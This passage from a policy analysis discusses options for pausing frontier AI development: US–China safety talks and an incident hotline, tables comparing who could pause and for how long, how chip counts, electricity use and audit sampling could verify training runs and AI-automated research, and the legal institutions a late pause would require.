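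Amodei's September essay also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. In response, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was similarly changing their mind about the speed of AI development.

Official relations improved later that month. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed to create an incident hotline. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on a new series of talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on his plans for the talks. He expected the countries to share methods of testing models before release and to use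 a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. One government could use a hotline to tell the other that it had found a dangerous model, but neither could use it to verify that the other had stopped training. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, but it did not settle their dispute over inspecting underground nuclear tests.

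At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This weakens the common argument that only China stands in the way of a deal. But Xi's call was easy to make, and he has not publicly offered to limit Chinese training runs or admit inspectors.

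The next table compares the four options. The lengths are rough, because they depend on estimates of lead time that people dispute.

| Who pauses | Longest likely pause | Can it happen repeatedly? | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Weeks to a few months | Yes for a few weeks at a time, probably not for months | A rival catches up |
| Leading US companies | Up to about a year if all take part | Yes, while each can see that the others comply | One company leaves, or a court objects |
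| US government | About a year, longer with a bigger lead | Yes, under a permanent law | China catches up, or the president changes course |
| Several governments with verification | Years | Yes, with a permanent body | A secret project, or a political break |

### Verifying training runs and research

A large training run is hard to hide. Suppose it needs 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as more than 300,000 American homes. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without learning anything about the developer's algorithms. The size of the industry's computing infrastructure makes the largest runs easier to find, although Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could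 soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* presents it as an obstacle to enforcement. Inspectors would find it harder to work out what each chip is doing.

Research done by AI is much easier to hide than a training run. If one chip can run ten copies of a model (an invented figure), 10,000 copies doing research need only 1,000 chips, one for every 290 in the training run. From outside the data centre, their work looks the same as answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, an inspector has to know what the model is working on, which may reveal the company's most valuable secrets. Even then, the inspector must distinguish capability research from safety research, and the two often use the same methods.

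Auditors can check a sample of the work instead. If 1% of a company's logged jobs break the rules, an auditor who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only one job in 10,000 breaks them, the chance falls to 3%. Sampling also misses jobs the company left out of the log, so someone has to check the log against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

Some rules take less judgement to enforce than others. If staff may use only models more than two months old, auditors need to check only which model they used and its age, not what the model was doing. An evaluator embedded in an American company could do this. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors similar access, so an international pause would probably start by restricting large training runs and rely on trust or spying for the rest.

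Banning only large training runs would work especially badly in a single late pause. By then AI may be able to do most AI research, so thousands of automated researchers could keep looking for better algorithms.

IFP wants governments and companies to develop the missing tools now. It proposes a consortium to build prototypes, hardware for testing them, and one fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends that intelligence agencies learn to monitor another country's computing power without its help, and that American negotiators use the talks with China to prepare verification measures. Developers would not have to stop anything during this work.

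### Whether pausing gets easier or harder

Dickens, who favours pausing as soon as possible, argues that waiting until human-level AI would make a pause harder. Such AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby strongly against stopping. It would speed up both safety and capability research, but probably capability research more, because progress there is easier to measure. If one person in a garage could do what once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would have much more trouble finding secret research.

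A developer that planned to use its lead to pause at the last minute would also have to choose between a certain loss from pausing and an uncertain disaster from continuing. Dickens expects the pressure to distort the developer's judgement. He adds that AI able to replace human labour could change society so much that the plan might no longer work.

The growth of AI investment supports the first reason. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June, and by late September the company's share prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. A reader of Dickens's post asked how selling shares to the public would affect a company's ability to pause. Altman delayed OpenAI's sale, partly because he thought the company could do its safety work better while private. Anthropic went ahead, and investors took its six-week delay calmly, but a year without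 new models would test them much more.

Smaller projects will also become more of a problem. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith uses, the run that takes 290,000 chips today will take about 4,500 in four years. Inspectors might miss a run that small, even if they could easily find one using 290,000 chips.

Growing military interest would make these problems worse, since armed forces often keep their most important projects secret and could seek an exemption from any pause. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that both leaders accepted a limit in November on how armies use AI. That limit still leaves armies free to develop more capable systems.

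Dickens offers an important counterargument to his own view. Many people already dislike AI, and if it starts taking their jobs, their anger may outweigh the money on the other side. Public pressure has already had some effect. In September, with midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress begged the House Speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI. But 17 days after the company leaders' statements, the main result was a voluntary accord.

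Anger about jobs may also come too late. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. If they succeed before most other jobs disappear, they will have taken that decisive step before public anger peaks. Voters might also demand the wrong measure, because a pause in training would not bring back jobs already lost to existing models. IFP fears that a backlash could produce badly designed rules, such as a ban on data centres that blocks helpful uses of AI along with dangerous ones.

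A pause may become easier to win politically but harder to enforce. Governments could therefore create the enforcement system while large projects are still easy to find, and keep it ready for when public support is strongest. If they wait for that support before building the system, they may win approval for a pause they cannot enforce.

### Institutions a late pause needs

| What a late pause needs | What existed in early December 2026 | Would short pauses create it? |
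|---|---|---|
| Legal power to stop training and internal use quickly | Proposals | Only if a law requires the pauses |
| Inspectors with guaranteed access | Evaluators whom companies admit voluntarily | They would give inspectors practice, but no right of entry |
| Records of which model does which job | Company logs, with no common standard | Yes |
| A way to count and monitor chips abroad | Research proposals and intelligence work | No |
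| A US–China procedure for starting and ending a pause | An agreed alert channel with no published procedure | Only if both countries pause |
| Legal protection for companies that stop together | A lawsuit and no formal exemption | No |

Voluntary short pauses would mostly create what a company can build by itself, such as access controls and records of how staff use each model. Even if repeated many times, they would not give inspectors the right to enter a building or governments the power to keep it closed.

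Mandatory short pauses would do much more to prepare for a long one. To require even a 14-day wait, Congress would have to define a frontier model, choose an agency, give its inspectors access and set penalties. Officials could later use most of the same system to order a six-month pause. During the short pauses, they would also find out which companies obeyed, at a time when a mistake would do little harm.

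No American law can make other countries pause. A two-week joint pause would let the United States and China test their hotline and whatever monitoring they could agree on, and neither would fall far behind if the other cheated. They would probably start by monitoring large training runs, but they would also need a way to check on automated research before they could rely on monitoring to enforce a late pause.
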